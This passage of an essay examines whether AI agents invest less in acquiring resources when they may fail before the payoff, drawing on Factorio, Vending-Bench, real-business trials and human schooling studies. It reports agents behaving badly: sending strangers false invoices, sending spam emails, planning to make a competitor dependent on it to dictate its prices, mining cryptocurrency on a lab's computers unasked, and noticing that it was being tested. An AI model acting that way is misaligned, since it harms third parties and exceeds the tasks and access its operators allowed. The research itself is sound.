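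Some training methods could lengthen the lag. *Long-MDR* (2026) found that training on long research tasks can stall when a model's choices become too similar, which would leave it few chances to rediscover an acquisition. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) adjusts the turn limit using the lengths of recent successful runs. If those runs all skipped a slow acquisition, the limit might not leave enough time for it. Cursor's results are more encouraging. Both the average result and the best of several attempts improved during training, so its model wasn't simply repeating a narrower set of solutions.

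Reliability can also rise after training. In *Blind Spots*, Qwen3.5-9B scored 25% with one set of software connecting it to its tools and 43% with another. Better software would not change habits stored in the model's weights, but an agent that planned could take its better results into account. Claude Sonnet 3.5 changed its behaviour within five contracts, but it became more cautious, and an agent overcoming an old reluctance would have to become less cautious.

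Because of the lag, a developer who runs safety tests on an agent just after its reliability improves may see it make fewer acquisitions than it would after more training.

### Telling the explanations apart

Experimenters could separate these explanations by varying an agent's reliability independently of the information it has about that reliability. They would need tasks that give reward along the way, because on many all-or-nothing tasks the best choice doesn't depend on reliability.

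| Experiment | If training produced the discount | If the agent plans | If the agent copies people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the agent that its runs now fail less often | No change | Acquires more at once | No change |
| Make runs more reliable without telling it | Acquires more only after further training | Acquires more once it notices | No change |
| Train two copies at different failure rates, then give both the same conditions and information | The copy trained at the higher rate acquires less | Both acquire equally | Both acquire equally |

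In the last experiment, both copies would also have to estimate their chance of success, since training might have changed their estimates as well as their habits. A real agent could combine all three influences, and the size of each change would then matter more than whether it occurred.

Experimenters would also need to measure how much the acquisition helped. Records of ordinary runs can mislead, because an agent that acquires mainly on hard tasks might seem to do worse when it acquires. Zhang proves that if a hidden factor affects both the action and the result, records of the text alone may not show even whether the action helped or hurt. A better method is to save the agent and its environment just before the choice, continue from that point both with and without the acquisition, and compare average results. Experimenters would have to keep length penalties and access rules the same,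 because either could discourage acquisition at any level of reliability.

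## What people and AI agents do when they may fail before the payoff

The effect of survival on investment is easier to observe in people than in AI agents. Researchers have studied events that changed how long some people could expect to live, to see whether those people then got more or less education.

### Schooling and survival

Between 1946 and 1953, better maternity care, free ambulances and malaria control cut maternal deaths in Sri Lanka from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 live births. Women had five children on average, so at the earlier rate their lifetime risk of dying in childbirth was about 9%. In *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) tested whether girls' education rose more, relative to boys', in districts where maternal deaths fell more. Boys served as a comparison group because they had the same schools and clinics but didn't face this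 risk.

The fall in deaths added 1.5 years (4.1%) to the time a girl could expect to live between the ages of 15 and 65. Girls' literacy rose by about one percentage point (2.5%) and their schooling by 0.17 years (4%). Adults past school age showed no significant change, as expected. The main literacy estimate is borderline significant (p = 0.06).

Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney also express the change as a hazard rate. A fall in a constant hazard rate from 1.10% to 0.93% a year would add the same 1.5 years, so families should respond as if their discount rate had dropped by 0.17 percentage points. Under the earlier rule for an agent whose earning rate rises by the same amount with every step, the best length of an acquisition is about 1/h, so this cut in h would lengthen it by 18%. Schooling rose by only 4%, but the rule predicts a rise of just over 4% if people also discount the future by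 3% a year out of impatience. An agent trained with a discount factor below 1 would also respond less to a gain in reliability.

The risk of maternal death in Sri Lanka came after school, during the years when education pays off, so the girls were like the agents in an earlier example for whom a lower hazard rate after step 50 made early acquisition more valuable. Families seem to have taken time to respond. A one-point fall in the maternal death rate was associated with a rise of only 0.2 points in girls' relative literacy a year later, but 1.2 points four years later. These estimates are imprecise, though, and literacy takes time to build even if families react at once.

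Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, studied Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, so the researchers could compare people who started with the same risk but differed in whether they inherited it. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1, meaning that a 10% shorter life expectancy went with about 10% less college attendance. However, early symptoms of Huntington's can make studying harder, which would also reduce education. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found elasticities between 0.6 and 1 in a very different setting.

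Together, the studies are good evidence that people invest less when they are less likely to live long enough to benefit. Schooling is also a suitable comparison because it delays earnings and then raises them for as long as a person works, much as an acquisition does for an agent with running reward.

Agents might not behave the same way, partly because they tend to overestimate their own chances of success, whereas people can see neighbours and relatives die. People also keep their education for life, while what an agent acquires may be useless to it once a run ends. Whether an agent responds to risk at all depends on its training and how it plans. Even if agents did respond as people do, the size of the response would be hard to predict, because the hazard rate in Sri Lanka fell by only 15%, while agents' 50% horizons have been growing several-fold each year.

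### Research in a factory game

Factorio is a video game in which players mine ore, build machines and connect them into factories. In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) had six language models play it by writing short programs. In the open-ended version, each model had 5,000 steps to build the largest factory it could, and its score was the value of everything it produced. Models could also spend goods on research, which unlocked better machines later. The researchers ran each model eight times.

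Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently invested in research. It also had the highest median score, at about 293,000, compared with about 55,000 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude began using electric mining drills, which it had unlocked through research, around step 3,000, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. Hopkins and colleagues credit the drills with this growth, but the totals don't show that the drills caused it, because Claude earned about 67 points per step before using them and about 50 afterwards. The drills may still have helped if growth had already slowed by then. Claude was also the best of the six models at building factories to order, so its higher score doesn't show how much the research contributed.

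The other models didn't behave as if they were avoiding a risky delay. An agent that heavily discounts the future should make whatever is most valuable now, but Gemini 2.0 Flash spent 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand. Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 could build simple automated factories when assigned the task, yet they rarely tried in the open-ended game. This suggests that they were poor at choosing their own goals.

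Mistakes also weren't fatal in this game. About 51% of Claude's programs produced an error, compared with 10% of GPT-4o's, but Claude invested more. Getting stuck was a more serious problem. In one run, GPT-4o misused the same command for 78 steps in a row and got the same error message each time, and GPT-4o mini twice gave up and kept asking for a reset. These breakdowns are closer to the kind of failure that matters for a discount, but Hopkins and colleagues didn't test whether models more prone to them invested less.

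### Stock for a vending machine

In Backlund and Petersson (2025), *Vending-Bench*, the agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, and its early investment is stock. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It orders goods from wholesalers by email, waits a few days for delivery, and then has to put them in the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

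Over five runs per model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But both models had runs in which they sold nothing. Often an agent assumed that its order had arrived as soon as the delivery date came, and tried to stock the machine too early. When that failed, a person could have waited a few hours for the delivery, but the agent acted erratically instead. After one such mistake, Claude declared the business closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

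The argument for a discount is about an agent that breaks down after ordering stock but before selling it. But Backlund and Petersson counted unsold stock at its purchase price, so an agent that broke down lost its future profit but not the money it had spent on stock. Large stocks also weren't always a sign of planning. In its most successful run, Claude kept buying new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage.

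Backlund and Petersson also varied the starting money and the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. Both affect how long the agent can last before it goes bankrupt:

| Starting money | Daily fee | Days the money lasts with no trading | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | $2 | 250 | The standard set-up |
| $100 | $2 | 50 | Far fewer units sold |
| $2,500 | $2 | 1,250 | Slightly more units sold, but results varied widely |
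| $500 | $5 | 100 | Every run ended before day 100 |
| $500 | $0 | No limit | No increase in units sold |

Without the fee, GPT-4o mini got stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. If it had been holding back because it might go bankrupt, removing the fee should have encouraged it to buy and sell more. This is some evidence against a discount in that model, though there were only five runs of each kind, and the researchers measured sales rather than spending on stock. Bankruptcy also differs from a breakdown because the agent can prevent it by selling goods, so a higher risk of bankruptcy could encourage it to buy stock to protect itself.

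In 2025 Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, released a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the agent runs the business for a full simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, so unsold goods count for nothing. An agent that breaks down after ordering goods but before selling them loses both what it paid and the profit it would have made.

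Newer models do far better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard lists averages of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra and $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. On average, all five models turned $500 into at least 18 times as much, which required repeatedly buying and selling stock. Some runs may still have failed, but early collapse can no longer be the usual outcome.

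Progress hasn't been steady, as Opus 5.5 made less than the older Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 did worse still. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it came 12th, partly because it placed only small orders and missed wholesale prices. It knew it was being tested and recalled details of the benchmark from the paper. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trick. This suspicion may have made it cautious about larger orders, although the report doesn't establish that. If so, even a reliable agent can hold back from investing because it distrusts its surroundings.

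An earlier model in the same family, Claude Fable 5, was much bolder. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model's plan to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Such a plan takes time to work, so it shows that a current model can seek a lasting advantage in a long run, but not that reliability was the reason. Andon Labs reports that similar behaviour appeared in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, largely disappeared in Opus 4.8, and then returned, which is hard to explain by reliability rising from one model to the next.

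### Real businesses with a few days to run

Agents have done much worse with real customers. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models a computer and $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). Over 72 hours, they earned nothing and spent about $360 in total on real-world transactions. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Among the very active models, Grok 4.5 sent unwanted emails to hundreds of job seekers, and Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for work it hadn't done.

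A similar test in late 2026 used stronger models. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business, although it made no sales. It spent $65 per business on advertising. The results page for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a business selling funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503, and another business that sold nothing and lost $18.

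Most investments in a new business have little time to pay off within three days, even for an agent that never fails, so spending very little may have been sensible. These tests can't distinguish a discount for unreliability from a response to a short deadline, or from simple inactivity. A longer test would help, particularly if some agents had 77 hours and others had several months.

### Choosing between sooner and later rewards

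In 2024 Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, using questions that economists normally put to people. GPT-3.5 favoured the earlier reward almost regardless of the amounts. GPT-4 responded to the amounts but still discounted the future much more steeply than people do.

These answers are weak evidence of how an agent would act during a task. The models had no use for the money and may have been imitating a person answering a survey. The later reward also had no stated risk of being lost, so a known hazard rate can't explain a steep discount in the answers.

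No published study appears to have varied an agent's reliability and measured how much it acquires. The closest is the Vending-Bench test with different fees, which changed the risk of bankruptcy for one weak model. A direct test could use the same game but give each run a known chance of ending at each step, 0.1% in some runs and 3% in others. An agent that discounts for failure should buy fewer slow improvements at 3%, and the researchers could calculate how many fewer.

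### Low returns or incoherence

Agents may also fail to invest because they are incoherent, meaning they don't pursue any goal steadily enough to carry out a plan. The wooden chests and the report to the FBI look more like incoherence than a judgement that investing wouldn't be worthwhile.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure this. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

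error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, such as always picking the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and approaches 1 if its failures follow no pattern.

Suppose investing is the right choice and an agent invests in a fraction q of its runs. If we score investing as 1 and not investing as 0, the average squared error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)², and the variance is q × (1 − q). Error-incoherence is then q. An agent that never invests has an error-incoherence of 0, because it makes the same mistake every time. One that invests in half of its runs, for no apparent reason, has an error-incoherence of 0.5. But if investing isn't worthwhile because the agent will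 probably fail before the payoff, never investing isn't an error.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests. Harder tasks also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same task and found that longer attempts were more incoherent even though they scored about as well. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones. That trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

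Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems on complex tasks are more likely to fail unpredictably than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. If so, agents might fail to invest in early acquisition, or invest and then forget why, on the long tasks where it could help most.

This conclusion calls for caution. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, by the same calculation as for q above, so a model that improves from passing 50% of the time to 90% becomes more "incoherent" while making only a fifth as many errors. That effect can't explain why longer attempts were more incoherent, since they scored about as well as shorter ones, but they may have been longer because the model had already run into trouble.

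An agent with a steady goal can also produce varied results. If it wants more compute, it might ask its operator in one run and open a cloud account in the next. The experiments used tasks with known correct answers, so they are weak evidence of what a model would pursue in an open-ended setting. Hägele and colleagues say they didn't study what causes the incoherence, and that the training goals for their tasks were well specified. They expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

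The measure also doesn't fit all the evidence on investment. Most models in Factorio regularly neglected research, and a mistake that a model makes every time counts as bias, so poor goal-setting can be quite consistent.

Incoherence and low returns can also occur together. An agent that often loses track of its task has a high hazard rate, so an acquisition is worth less to it, whether or not it takes this into account. To separate the two explanations, experimenters could change only how much an acquisition increases output. If better mining drills tripled output instead of raising it by half, an agent that responds to returns should do more research, while one that fails to invest because it can't keep to a plan should change much less.

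### Acquisition that nobody requested

Agents have also occasionally acquired things that nobody asked them to. Alibaba researchers reported in 2025–26 that an agent in training had used their computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mining wasn't part of its task and had no evident payoff for the agent, so calculating the return on the task wouldn't have predicted the mining, however reliable the agent was.
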